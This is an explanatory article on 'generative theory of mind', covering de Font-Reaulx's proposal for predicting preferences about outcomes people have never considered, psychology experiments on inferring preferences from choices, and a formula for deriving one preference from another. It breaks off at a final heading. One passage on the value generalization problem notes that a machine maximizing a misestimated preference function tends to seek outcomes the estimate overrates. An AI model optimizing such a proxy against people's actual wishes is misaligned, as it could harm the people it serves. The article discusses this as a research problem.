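# Generative theory of mind: how people predict each other's preferences about things never considered

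## What does it mean to predict a preference about something never considered?

Generative theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person would want in a situation they have never thought about. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx named the ability in 2023. It interests psychologists who study how people understand each other, philosophers who study desire, and computer scientists who want machines to learn what people prefer.

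De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of a cousin of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He does not know the cousin but is highly confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He has never seen the cousin react to a scorpion, and the cousin may never have thought about scorpions, so his confidence must come from something else. He says he assumes the cousin cares about health and an unharmed body, sees that a scorpion threatens both, and draws the conclusion. Here de Font-Reaulx is the observer, who makes the prediction, and the cousin is the target, whose preference he predicts.

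The prediction depends on assumptions about the cousin, and de Font-Reaulx would have to withdraw it if the cousin turned out to breed scorpions as a hobby. The example also doesn't show how people reach the answer. Someone could imagine a scorpion in their own bedroom, or recall that hardly anybody likes scorpions, without reasoning about the cousin's health. All of these methods give the same answer here, so although the example illustrates that people make such predictions, it is a poor test of how they make them.

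### Where the term comes from

De Font-Reaulx introduced the term in "Generative Theory of Mind and the Value Misgeneralization Problem", an essay that won a $5,000 final prize in the 2023 AI Alignment Awards, a contest for new ideas on keeping AI systems to the goals people intend. The scorpion appears in a shorter paper, which he contributed as a poster to a 2023 workshop on AI and moral psychology at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and released as a preprint in May 2025. His curriculum vitae (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) lists both as non-archival papers, separately from his peer-reviewed work.

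Cognitive scientists use the same words in a slightly different sense. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built a computer model of how observers predict the feelings of contestants on a British game show. Two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half; if only one steals, that player gets everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. Observers who learn only what the players chose readily predict, for example, that a player who split while the other stole will feel disappointment, envy and contempt. To imitate these observers, the model first infers which preferences and beliefs would have led the player to that choice, then compares the result with them, and finally uses the comparison to predict twenty emotions.

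The model is "generative" here because it starts with a set of preferences and beliefs and generates the actions that a person with such a mind would probably take. *AutoToM* (2025), a paper on automating this kind of reasoning, calls the same type of model Bayesian theory of mind. The model is useful because an observer can also run it backwards, from an action to the mental states that could have caused it. De Font-Reaulx instead uses "generative" to mean generating a preference that the observer had no direct evidence for. The two uses are closely related. He proposes to extend the Bayesian models of the cognitive scientist Rebecca Saxe and others, and Saxe is one of the researchers behind the game-show study.

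They differ in what would count as success, though. Houlihan and colleagues want to reproduce observers' intuitive theory, and they say they do not test whether that theory is accurate. A model that reproduced it perfectly would also reproduce the observers' mistakes. De Font-Reaulx, by contrast, needs the predictions to be true of the target.

### What counts as a preference

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to people and predict their behaviour. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff. A shopper uses theory of mind when he sees a friend who hates anchovies pick up a can of them and concludes that the friend thinks it is tuna.

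A preference is how much a person would favour one outcome over another, such as tea over coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that such an evaluation is both comparative and subjective, meaning that it belongs to a person and is not a claim that one drink is impersonally better. De Font-Reaulx mostly writes "value" where other authors write "preference", and he formally defines a value as a pair ⟨*o*, *v*⟩, where *o* is a single outcome and *v* is a number for how highly the person rates it. Comparing the values of two outcomes then gives a preference between them. On the account that Fanciullo (2025) defends in *Preference as Desire*, to prefer tea to coffee is just to desire tea more than coffee. Some researchers would resist using "value" and "preference" interchangeably, among them Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who dispute in *Beyond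 Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences adequately represent human values. But de Font-Reaulx uses "value" to mean only a psychological fact about a person, and he invites readers to substitute "desire" or "preference".

Preferences are described in terms of outcomes rather than things because which thing a person prefers depends on what she wants it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Nobody can say which she prefers without knowing whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. An outcome is a state of affairs, which de Font-Reaulx treats as the set of all fully detailed ways the world could be in which it holds. "A scorpion in the bedroom" covers both a live scorpion on the pillow and a dead one in a glass case. An observer who predicts the cousin's reaction has implicitly guessed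 which version the cousin would have in mind.

Utility is a number that stands for how strongly a person prefers an option. Suppose someone's utilities are 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 4 for water. On the weakest reading, these numbers only rank tea above coffee and coffee above water. On a stronger reading, which economists call cardinal, the sizes of the gaps also matter, so going from coffee to tea is twice as large an improvement as going from water to coffee. Neither reading explains why the person wants tea, and de Font-Reaulx thinks this omission has led researchers to overlook what makes preferences predictable.

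The missing information is largely about which preferences depend on which. Someone has an intrinsic preference for an outcome if they want it "for its own sake", the traditional phrase recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002). They have an instrumental preference for it if they want it because they believe it will bring about something else they want. Most people who get a flu vaccination, for example, want it only because they want to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx cites a longer chain from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in which a man says he exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness hurts, but can give no further reason for hating pain. People can also want the same thing in both ways, as many do who run for their health and also like running.

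De Font-Reaulx uses a definition to explain how people can have preferences about things that have never crossed their minds. A person's valuation of an outcome is "how the agent would judge the outcome if they encountered it". The cousin therefore already dislikes having a scorpion in the bedroom, in the sense that the cousin would judge it bad on finding one there.

There is precedent for defining a mental state by what a person *would* do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and cannot be bothered to go shopping. On the most widely held theory of desire, she still wants the mango because she is disposed to get one, whether or not she ever acts. De Font-Reaulx goes further. Janet is already thinking about mangoes, whereas his definition relies on a judgement that the target has never begun to make.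 Philosophers have doubts about whether there is always one definite judgement to find; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, allows for gaps in a person's preferences that the person could fill in several different ways. De Font-Reaulx's thinking has also changed. In a summary of his doctoral dissertation published by the University of Michigan, he argues that rational agents estimate the value of an option, much as they might estimate its weight, rather than determine it.

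### Four grades of novelty

"Never considered" covers very different cases. It helps to separate four of them:

1. A new item of a familiar kind. A listener hears a band for the first time, after years of listening to similar bands.
2. A new combination of familiar features. Someone who has lived on a noisy street, and at another time in a flat with a garden, views a flat that has both the noise and the garden.
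3. An outcome new to the target but known to others. The scorpion belongs here, and so does the birth of a first child.
4. An outcome without precedent for anyone, such as the use of a technology that does not exist yet, or a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

The grades differ in the evidence an observer can draw on. For the new band, the observer has plenty of evidence from the target's own listening history and the reactions of other people with similar histories. De Font-Reaulx points out that Spotify already predicts his taste in unfamiliar bands from correlations in its many users' data. For the flat, the observer knows how the target felt about each feature separately but has to assume something about how those feelings combine, since a person who loves oysters and loves chocolate may not love them together. For the first child, the target's own history is little help, so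 the observer has to rely on the reports of other parents, who may differ from the target in the ways that matter. When an outcome has no precedent, there are no such reports, and the observer can only reason from what the target cares about and how the outcome would affect it.

So evidence at one grade need not carry over to the next. A method that is very good at picking songs might rely entirely on correlations that nobody could have for an unprecedented event. Success with unprecedented events need not carry over to songs either, because the more novel case is sometimes easier to predict. Whether a friend will like a particular song can depend on quirks of taste that no amount of reasoning would reveal, while almost anyone can predict that the friend would not want a new kind of disaster to destroy their city. De Font-Reaulx emphasizes cases like the disaster and is surely right about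 them, but they are easy for the same reason as the scorpion case. The outcome damages nearly everything people care about, and nearly everyone would agree. Unprecedented cases are harder when a person's concerns conflict, as when someone who longs for more time, loves her bed and distrusts new medicines is offered a drug that removes the need for sleep. Confidence about the scorpion case does little to help an observer predict whether she would want the drug.

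### The value generalization problem

De Font-Reaulx is interested in unprecedented cases because he wants machines that act on a person's preferences to be able to predict them. He represents all of the person's preferences as a function, *V*, that assigns a number to every outcome the person cares about. *S* is the part of *V* that the person ever communicates, in words or by behaviour. The machine forms its own estimate, *V*′, and de Font-Reaulx assumes for the sake of argument that it then acts to maximize *V*′. Even if *V*′ agrees with *V* everywhere in *S*, the two may differ outside *S*. He calls predicting the rest of *V* from *S* the value generalization problem. It would remain even if the machine correctly interpreted every word and action it observed.

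Asking people about every possible outcome would take too long. If outcomes differed in only thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion combinations, and a person who rated one per second without sleeping would need about 34 years. A simple rule would make this unnecessary. If people valued things exactly in proportion to the pleasure and pain involved, for example, a machine could learn that rule and apply it to anything. But De Font-Reaulx lists things people value that have nothing obvious in common, including burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

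The remaining method is statistics, which works for songs, but he gives two reasons why it won't work for everything. First, many of the situations people care about are too personal for the population to offer a reliable precedent. High earners may tend to prefer opera to country music, but we can't use such correlations to work out what a particular person wants in a particular family quarrel. Second, when an outcome has no precedent at all, there is no data to correlate.

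The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because a machine that can bring about many kinds of outcomes has to predict preferences about far more than a program that only chooses the next song. Those outcomes include far-fetched catastrophes, for which there is little or no data. Errors are also more dangerous when a machine searches for whatever scores highest on *V*′, because the search tends to find outcomes that *V*′ overrates. A few bad mistakes among millions of good predictions could therefore be enough to do harm.

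De Font-Reaulx proposes solving this problem the way he thinks people do when they think about the cousin. On his account, people want many things for the sake of other things, so their preferences are connected, and an observer who knows some of them can derive more. In *Paul de Font-Reaulx*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, he describes the aim more ambitiously, as a machine that could predict people's preferences when they have failed to state them or have stated them wrongly.

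De Font-Reaulx says that his prize essay offers no method anyone could use now, and he thinks one would require a better scientific understanding of how preferences fit together. The workshop paper ends with a question that correct prediction would not answer. If a man wants to smoke only because he falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless, should a machine help him get what he wants, or what he would want if he knew the facts? De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open.

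The most important caveat concerns human accuracy. His argument that preferences are predictable starts from the observation that people already predict them, even for outcomes nobody has considered before. In the summary of the prize essay, he concedes that the argument relies on empirical claims "which could relatively easily be false", and gives the example of how accurately people can predict each other's values. If people are much worse at this than they think, his main evidence would cover only the easy cases. A better method might still predict preferences where people fail, but nobody could cite everyday human success as proof that such a method exists.

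## How do people infer tastes from choices and carry them over to new options?

To predict what someone will like, an observer can often start with that person's past choices. Psychologists have mostly studied this with small things such as sweets, packed lunches and films. Their experiments cover new items of a familiar kind and new combinations of familiar features, but not unfamiliar experiences such as eating a scorpion or having a first child.

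One well-tested account, called inverse decision-making, is that people reason backwards from a choice to the preferences that probably led to it, like the observers in the game-show model. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if hers was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the sandwich to get the cookie. An observer therefore needs to know what else was on offer to infer much from her order.

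### The inference step by step

The account starts with a model of the person choosing, in which the utility of an option is the sum of the utilities its features have for her. If eggplant is worth 3 to Alice and a cookie is worth 2, a box with both is worth 5.

She tends to choose the option with the highest total, though not every time. Jern and colleagues express this with the logit rule, which economists use to analyse what consumers buy:

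P(choosing option *j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂) + … + exp(*U*ₙ)]

*U*ⱼ is the total utility of option *j*, *n* is the number of options, and exp(*U*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *U*. Two options with equal totals are equally likely to be chosen. An option that is one point ahead is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as its rival, and one that is two points ahead is about 7.4 times as likely. The utilities are therefore cardinal, meaning that the size of the gaps between them matters as well as their order. The randomness stands for whatever the observer can't see. For example, someone who passes over her favourite sweet may be counting calories or want a change.

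Jara-Ettinger and colleagues gave the name "naive utility calculus" to people's general expectation that others will mostly choose what brings them more utility. An observer can use this expectation to learn, because Bayes' rule leads from the choice, which is visible, to the utilities, which are not:

P(*u* | choice) = P(choice | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(choice)

Here *u* is one possible set of utilities. P(*u*), the prior, is how probable the observer thought that set was before seeing the choice. P(choice | *u*) is how likely a person with those utilities would be to choose this way, which the logit rule gives. P(choice) is how likely the choice was, averaged over all the sets of utilities the observer considers possible. The result, called the posterior, is how probable the observer should think the set is after seeing the choice.

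An observer can learn about a person's tastes from a choice only if some tastes make that choice more likely than others do. Nearly everyone would take a bag of four sweets over a bag of one, so an observer who sees someone do that learns very little about how much that person likes any particular sweet in the bag.

### A worked example

Jern and colleagues work through a small case. A person can take one of three items, A, B or X, and takes X. To keep the numbers simple, each item is worth either 1 or 2 to her. The observer starts out thinking that any item has a 0.6 chance of being worth 1 and a 0.4 chance of being worth 2. The logit rule gives the chance that she would take X, which also depends on what A and B are worth:

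| Utilities of A and B | Prior probability | Chance of taking X if X is worth 1 | Chance of taking X if X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.36 | 0.333 | 0.576 |
| One is 1, the other 2 | 0.48 | 0.212 | 0.422 |
| Both 2 | 0.16 | 0.155 | 0.333 |
| Weighted average | | 0.247 | 0.463 |

So a person who values X at 2 would take it about 46% of the time, and a person who values it at 1 about 25% of the time. Weighting these by the prior gives 0.4 × 0.463 = 0.185 for the high utility and 0.6 × 0.247 = 0.148 for the low one. Since 0.185 is 56% of the sum, the probability that X has the high utility rises from 0.40 to 0.56.

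The probability depends on what else was on offer. If she had taken X over A alone, it would have risen to only 0.51, because she would have turned down one item instead of two. If she had taken a bag with A and X over a bag with only B, it would have risen to 0.45, since she might have wanted A, and two items are usually better than one. If every bag had contained X, it would have stayed at 0.40.

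An estimate of what X is worth is not yet a prediction about a new option. Suppose that she must now choose between X and D, an item the observer has never seen her accept or refuse. Jern and colleagues don't take this step, but their numbers are enough to do so. All the observer has for D is the prior. By the logit rule, she takes X with probability 0.73 if X is worth more than D, 0.50 if they are worth the same, and 0.27 if X is worth less. This gives:

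- If X is worth 2, the chance that X beats D is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.64.
- If X is worth 1, it is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.41.
- The observer gives these two cases probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, so the prediction is 0.56 × 0.64 + 0.44 × 0.41 = 0.54.

Before the observer had seen anything, the figure was 0.50. One choice has moved the prediction by about four percentage points.

More evidence improves the prediction, up to a point. If she had taken X over A and B three times in a row, X would have the high utility with probability 0.80, and the prediction would rise to 0.59. Even if an observer were certain that X was worth 2, the prediction couldn't exceed 0.64, because D would still be unknown and she doesn't always take the better item. Wider gaps between the made-up utilities would raise this limit, but an observer can know a good deal about someone's taste and still have only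 a weak prediction about her next choice.

### Older theories of attribution

Social psychologists had earlier proposed that people infer preferences more directly, from surface cues of a choice. According to Jones and Davis's correspondent inference theory (1965), a feature found only in the chosen option was probably the reason for choosing it, and the more features that option has, the less sure an observer can be that any one of them was the attraction. Kelley's 1973 theory also covers repeated choices, as when someone picks the same thing on three occasions.

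These principles are sensible, and inverse decision-making agrees with them. They follow from the logit rule and Bayes' rule, as the variations on the worked example illustrate, so nobody has to write them down. The attribution theorists had no complete list of principles, and in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, Jern and Kemp identify a cue that, to their knowledge, nobody had noticed. A person who takes a single X over one bag of three sweets seems to like X more than a person who takes it over three bags of one sweet each, although both give up three sweets.

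The older theories also had no way to settle conflicts between principles. Newtson found such a conflict in 1974, when he asked participants to compare two people who had each agreed to babysit for a professor. One had given up more to do so, which suggests a stronger wish to please the professor, but had also gained more from babysitting, which suggests a weaker one. Participants thought the person who had gained less and given up less had the stronger wish, and Newtson could not explain why.

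Jern and colleagues recruited 160 people online for their second experiment, which repeated the comparison with sweets as one of eight. Lee chooses a bag with X and A over a bag with B and C and a bag with D and E. Rachel chooses X alone over C alone and E alone. Participants judged that Rachel likes X more, as the model predicts. If Rachel loves X, neither of the other sweets can be worth more to her. If Lee loves X, another bag may still hold two sweets that together are worth more to him than X and A, so loving X is less likely to lead to his choice than to Rachel's. With the utilities and prior of the worked example, the probability that X is worth 2 is 0.556 for Rachel and 0.545 for Lee. It would be hard to find such a small difference by verbal argument. Participants' average ratings also differed in the direction the model predicted in the other seven comparisons, although the experiment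 was too small to show whether the sizes of the differences matched.

### How closely people's judgements match the model

The first experiment in the same paper is a more demanding test. Jern and colleagues gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had supposedly made. For about half of the students, the options were bags of sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X. For the others, the options were sets of electric shocks, and they ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. Jern, Lucas and Kemp's earlier report of the experiment, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, lists all 47 choices in the students' average order for sweets. The students ranked a choice of X alone over a bag of four other sweets as the strongest evidence, and choices with only one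 bag on offer as the weakest.

For sweets, the correlation between the model's ranking and the students' average ranking was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For shocks it was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model ranked choices by the expected utility of X or by the probability that X was the person's favourite. The researchers had not fitted the model to the students' answers. They also showed that the model needs both halves of Bayes' rule. For sweets, a ranking based only on how likely the choice would be if X were the favourite had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' ranking. A ranking based only on how surprising the choice was did better, at 0.74, but it misplaced some choices, such as picking one of four bags that all contained X. That choice is unlikely by chance, but it is no evidence that the person likes X.

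The figure of 0.98 is an average, and individual students matched the model less closely, especially for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students in the final shock analysis, a formula that used a single surface cue fitted better than the model, though the best cue differed from student to student. Many people may therefore use shortcuts when the options are unpleasant. The earlier report also leaves open the possibility that people use surface cues to approximate the Bayesian answer, so the match does not show that anyone carries out the calculation. In June 2018 *Cognition*, which published the paper, added a one-page correction, *Corrigendum to "People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making"*, so the exact figures are worth checking against it.

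A third experiment tested whether observers allow for noise in other people's choices. If they expected others always to take the better option, they would learn nothing from seeing someone repeat a choice. Thirty participants judged repeated choices to be stronger evidence of a preference, and their judgments also fit the noisy model in the other comparisons. Jern and colleagues suspect that whether people expect noise depends on the situation, since nobody expects a person to waver between $10 and $20.

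In all three experiments, the people who chose the sweets and shocks were imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check the participants' judgments against. The results show how people reason from choices, but testing how accurately they predict preferences would take a different kind of experiment.

### Predicting choices among new films

In *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016) had observers predict real people's choices. The researchers invented 32 films, with posters and plot summaries, so that nobody could already know them. Each film was positive or negative in tone, historical or futuristic, and a romance or an action film, making eight types with four films each. An observer first watched someone choose between pairs from one half of the films, then predicted that person's choices between pairs from the other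 half.

For comparison, the researchers used a logit model that gives each of the three features a weight. It estimates the weights from the choices in the first half and applies them in the second. The weights belong to features rather than particular films, so the model can use past choices to score a film that the target has never chosen or refused.

The researchers began with a target that was as easy as possible to predict, a computer program that chose between films using fixed weights and no randomness. Fifty people online watched 48 of its choices, believing that an earlier participant had made them, while keywords showed each film's features. The observers then correctly predicted 77% of the program's choices among new films, where guessing would give 50%. The reported test statistic of 24.27 is too large for the reported average and spread, which imply about 8.7, but the score is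 far above chance either way.

In the main experiment, the targets were human. Forty-nine people from the Stanford community chose films for themselves on one day. On another day, each watched an earlier participant's choices from one half of the films and predicted that participant's choices from the other half. They were right 57% of the time, or about 32 of 56 pairs, compared with the 28 expected from guessing. The logit model, given the same choices, was right 59% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

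People did about as well as a sensible statistical method, but neither did well. The main reason seems to be that the targets' choices contained little pattern to learn. When Vélez and colleagues trained the model on half of a person's own choices and tested it on the other half, it was right only 61% of the time, and only 54% in a separate online sample. Observers were also more accurate about the targets whose choices the model predicted more accurately (correlation 0.36), which suggests they picked up the pattern where there was one.

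However, someone might have been able to do better than 59%, because the model uses only three features and a target may have cared about something else in the plots or posters. The experiment can't distinguish a person with fickle tastes from a person whose steady tastes depend on something other than those three features.

Observers could also have ignored the target and answered from their own tastes. Vélez and colleagues tested for this by adding a number, η, to the model. At η = 0, an observer's predictions depend only on what the target chose, and at η = 1 they depend only on what the observer likes. The best-fitting values were most often near 0, with a smaller group of observers near 1 and others spread in between. A stricter test scored the models on predictions left out of the fitting. In that test, a mixture of the two strategies beat both pure ones for 7 of the 49 observers.

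The researchers call this analysis exploratory and note that η means little when an observer and a target like the same films, because both strategies then give the same answers. Relying on one's own tastes is also not necessarily an error, since it can be a reasonable guess when there is little evidence about the other person.

### Hesitation as evidence

In everyday life, an observer also sees how long someone takes to decide. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, describe a friend who instantly chooses a film over a hike but thinks for a while before choosing a film over a museum. She chose the film both times, so her choices alone don't reveal whether she prefers the museum or the hike. Her hesitation suggests that she likes the museum more than the hike.

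To capture this, Gates and colleagues replace the logit rule with the drift diffusion model, a standard model of how people make quick decisions. Evidence for one option or the other builds up in noisy steps, and the person decides when the balance of evidence reaches a threshold. The average speed of the build-up is

μ = β(*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ)

where *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are the utilities of the two options and β is how sensitive the person is to the difference. A large difference in utility therefore tends to produce a fast decision. The observer again uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards, now from the choice and the time together.

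In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of a person who took 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls. They then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on what was in effect a 0 to 50 scale. Each extra second lowered the rating by nearly 3 points, though about one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum. In the second experiment, the person chose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9, and participants predicted a choice they hadn't seen, between B and C. The model predicts C, and Gates and colleagues report that participants' predictions matched the model. In later experiments, participants also adjusted for whether the person was being cautious or careless, as they should, since a quick decision reveals less about someone who isn't paying much attention.

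Predicting a choice between B and C is closer to generative theory of mind than ranking cards is, because nobody had seen the person compare those two items. But the observer had seen both items before, and the researchers had scripted the decision times, so again there was no real preference to predict. The observers' reasoning does have some outside support. In experiments on choices between foods and between gambles, which Gates and colleagues review, people decided faster when their preference was stronger.

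### Children

The ability starts early, in a simple form. Vélez and colleagues cite a 1997 study of 14- and 18-month-olds by Repacholi and Gopnik as evidence that infants can set aside their own tastes and give another person the food that person clearly likes. To do this, an infant has to understand that tastes differ, but doesn't have to predict a preference about anything new.

Older children can use the strength of a preference as well as its direction. In a study by Hu and colleagues (2015), which Gates and colleagues summarize, young children watched a puppet that always chose object B over A and chose C over A less consistently. They inferred that the puppet preferred B to C, although they had never seen it choose between those two.

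Lucas and colleagues (2014) compared children's judgements about eleven observed choices with the predictions of a logit model almost identical to the one in the experiment with sweets and shocks. The children's conclusions changed with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though this doesn't mean that they know the rule. Jern and colleagues considered the results consistent with inverse decision-making but thought eleven choices too few for a thorough test, which is partly why they used 47 with adults.

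### When features don't simply add up

All of these models assume that an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features. Often it isn't. A combination can be worth less than the sum, as with the oysters and chocolate, or more, as with a Blu-ray disc and a Blu-ray player. Such interactions affect what an observer can learn from a choice as well as what they should predict. If someone takes a bag with X, A and B, and A and B go well together, that pair may explain the choice, so the observer has less reason to think the person likes X.

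The logit rule also goes wrong when two options are near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter has no new reason to leave the car at home, but under the logit rule the extra bus makes driving less likely. An observer who sees the commuter drive anyway would therefore infer a stronger liking for the car. Other rules avoid this mistake, including the probit rule, which lets an observer treat the two buses as substitutes. Jern and colleagues found that the probit rule fitted their students' rankings almost as well as the logit rule did, so their evidence supports the general idea of reasoning backwards from choices more than it supports any one formula.

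Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning Structured Preferences*, built a computational model of how people learn preferences with a more complex internal structure. According to Jern and colleagues, the paper found evidence that people take some interactions between features into account when inferring preferences and predicting later choices, but the idea needs much more testing. Such interactions matter a great deal in cases like the noisy flat with a garden, where adding up the two features will mislead an observer if the person likes gardens for the quiet.

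### Features nobody has seen the person choose

Even with a perfect rule for combining features, an observer can learn only about features that were present in the observed choices. Item D in the worked example did not appear in any of them. If the observer treats the utilities of different items as independent, as that example does, the person's choices among A, B and X don't change what the observer believes about D. If she had to choose between D and another unseen item, E, the observer would give each a probability of exactly 0.50.

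The prior can help, because in real life an observer knows that more people like cookies than eggplant, and may know that people who enjoy one thing tend to enjoy another. This is information about people in general, or a guess based on the observer's own tastes, rather than something learned from the target's choices. Jern and colleagues deliberately gave their participants no such information, and they leave the origin of people's priors to future research.

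An observer can also describe the new thing in terms of familiar features. This worked for the films because Vélez and colleagues had built every film from the same three features. With real films, they note, an observer must first discover which features matter to the target, since one person may go by the reviews and another by the cast. The scorpion is harder still. The cousin may well have avoided other threats to health, but to class the scorpion as one, an observer would have to know what scorpions do to people, which no record of the cousin's choices contains.

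## How can one preference be worked out from another?

Most observers know that scorpions sting people, and they can assume that the cousin knows it too. De Font-Reaulx bases his proposal on this kind of knowledge. An observer who knows what someone wants, and what that person believes will lead to it, can work out a preference that the person has never shown.

His example is Miriam, who doesn't want to catch the flu and believes that a vaccine would make it less likely. Someone who knows both facts can infer that she wants the vaccine and will probably get it, even if she has never mentioned vaccines. Someone who sees her getting the vaccine can also reason in the other direction, inferring that she wants it and therefore that she wants to avoid the flu. This inference is less certain, since she might be getting it to protect her grandmother or satisfy her employer.

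In inverse decision-making, an observer explains a person's choice by inferring a preference behind it. De Font-Reaulx extends this to explaining one preference by another, on the same assumption that people pursue what they want in ways that make sense given their beliefs. He compares a person's preferences to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the pieces already in place help show which others fit.

### The formula

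In an appendix, he proposes a way to calculate how much a person values an outcome *o*:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + Impact(*o*, *x*₂) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ)

V(*o*) is the total value of *o* to the target, intrinsic and instrumental together. r(*o*) is the intrinsic part, or what *o* would be worth to her if it made no difference to anything else she cares about. The outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the things she believes *o* would affect. Impact is the difference *o* makes to her prospects for each of them:

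Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*)P(*x* | *o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x* | *o*)] − [V(*x*)P(*x* | ¬*o*) + V(¬*x*)P(¬*x* | ¬*o*)]

Here ¬*x* means that *x* doesn't happen, and P(*x* | *o*) is the probability of *x* given that *o* happens. The first pair of brackets holds what she can expect, as far as *x* is concerned, if *o* happens. The other pair holds what she can expect if it doesn't. Since *x* either happens or doesn't, the whole expression simplifies to

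Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) − V(¬*x*)] × [P(*x* | *o*) − P(*x* | ¬*o*)]

Impact is how much she cares whether *x* happens, multiplied by how much she thinks *o* changes the probability of *x*. If either number is zero, *x* gives her no reason to want *o*.

Suppose that Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks that her risk of catching it this winter is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without. The injection would give her a sore arm, which costs her 1. Then

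V(vaccine) = −1 + (−100 − 0) × (0.04 − 0.10) = −1 + 6 = +5

so she wants the vaccine. Other people can reach a different answer from the same formula:

| Person | Cost of the injection | Value of having the flu | Believed risk with vaccine | Believed risk without | Value of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam | 1 | −100 | 4% | 10% | +5 |
| Believes the vaccine does nothing | 1 | −100 | 10% | 10% | −1 |
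| Believes she is already immune | 1 | −100 | 0% | 0% | −1 |
| Is terrified of needles | 8 | −100 | 4% | 10% | −2 |
| Hardly minds the flu | 1 | −10 | 4% | 10% | −0.4 |

The probabilities are the target's own. Even an observer who is certain that the vaccine works should predict that the woman who thinks it does nothing won't want it. To use the formula, the observer needs to know what the target cares about, how much she cares about it, and what she believes leads to what.

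Once an observer has a figure for how much Miriam dislikes the flu, they can use it to predict her preferences about things other than vaccines. If she believes that sitting next to a coughing stranger on a train would add five percentage points to her risk of flu, that risk lowers the seat's value to her by 5. The observer can predict this even if she has never thought about where to sit on trains. The logit model of the previous section could not have predicted it from her past choices of seat if none of them had involved a coughing stranger.

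De Font-Reaulx calls this version of Impact simplified, and he adds two refinements so that observers don't mistake a correlation for an effect. Suppose most of the vaccinated people Miriam knows work on hospital wards, where flu is common, and 12% of her vaccinated acquaintances catch it each winter, compared with 10% of her unvaccinated friends. Hearing that a stranger has had the vaccine would then rightly raise her estimate of the stranger's risk. With those percentages, the formula would give the vaccine a value of −3, even though Miriam doesn't think it causes flu.

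One refinement is to replace *o* with do(*o*), the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The observer imagines an intervention in Miriam's picture of the world that gives her the vaccine without changing any of the things that usually lead people to get it. Her job stays the same, so her exposure to the virus does too, and the relevant risks are again 4% and 10%. The other refinement is to replace the probability of *x* given *o* with the probability that *x* *would* happen if *o* did. In Pearl's framework, both changes give the same number, so the do-notation alone is probably enough for most purposes.

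De Font-Reaulx's formula subtracts the value of what would have happened anyway, so that it counts only the difference the vaccine makes. A standard method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, instead calculates the total value of being in a particular state. By that method, he points out, being vaccinated is worth the same to Miriam whether or not she was already immune.

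### Counting an effect twice

The formula goes wrong when one consequence leads to another, because it counts the value of the later one more than once. De Font-Reaulx adds up the impact on every outcome that *o* causally bears on, using each outcome's total value, V(*x*), which already includes the value of whatever follows from *x*.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 points Miriam loses by having the flu are for feeling ill, and the other 40 are for lost wages. Flu always costs her those wages, and nothing else does. The vaccine's impact on the flu is +6, as before. This already includes the wages, so the right total is still +5. Counting the wages separately would add 40 × 0.06 = 2.4, because the vaccine lowers the chance of losing them from 10% to 4%, and would wrongly raise the total to +7.4.

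Listing only the flu doesn't fully prevent double counting. If an observer also uses the formula to work out the value of ¬*x*, not having the flu, they get +40, since avoiding the flu saves her wages. The gap between having the flu and not having it then grows from 100 to 140, which counts the wages twice. The vaccine example avoided this only because it fixed the value of not having the flu at 0.

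Using intrinsic values for the consequences removes both errors:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum, over every consequence *x*, of [r(*x*) − r(¬*x*)] × [P(*x* | do(*o*)) − P(*x* | do(¬*o*))]

For Miriam this gives −1 + 60 × 0.06 + 40 × 0.06 = +5. The drawback is that the observer has to trace the consequences all the way to the things she wants for their own sake. It is often easier to stop at the flu and use one figure for how bad she finds it overall, as long as the observer doesn't also count the wages separately. The published formula's double counting doesn't undermine the idea that one preference depends on another, but a program that applied the formula to long chains of consequences would exaggerate how much people care about things with many knock-on effects.

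### Asking people for their reasons

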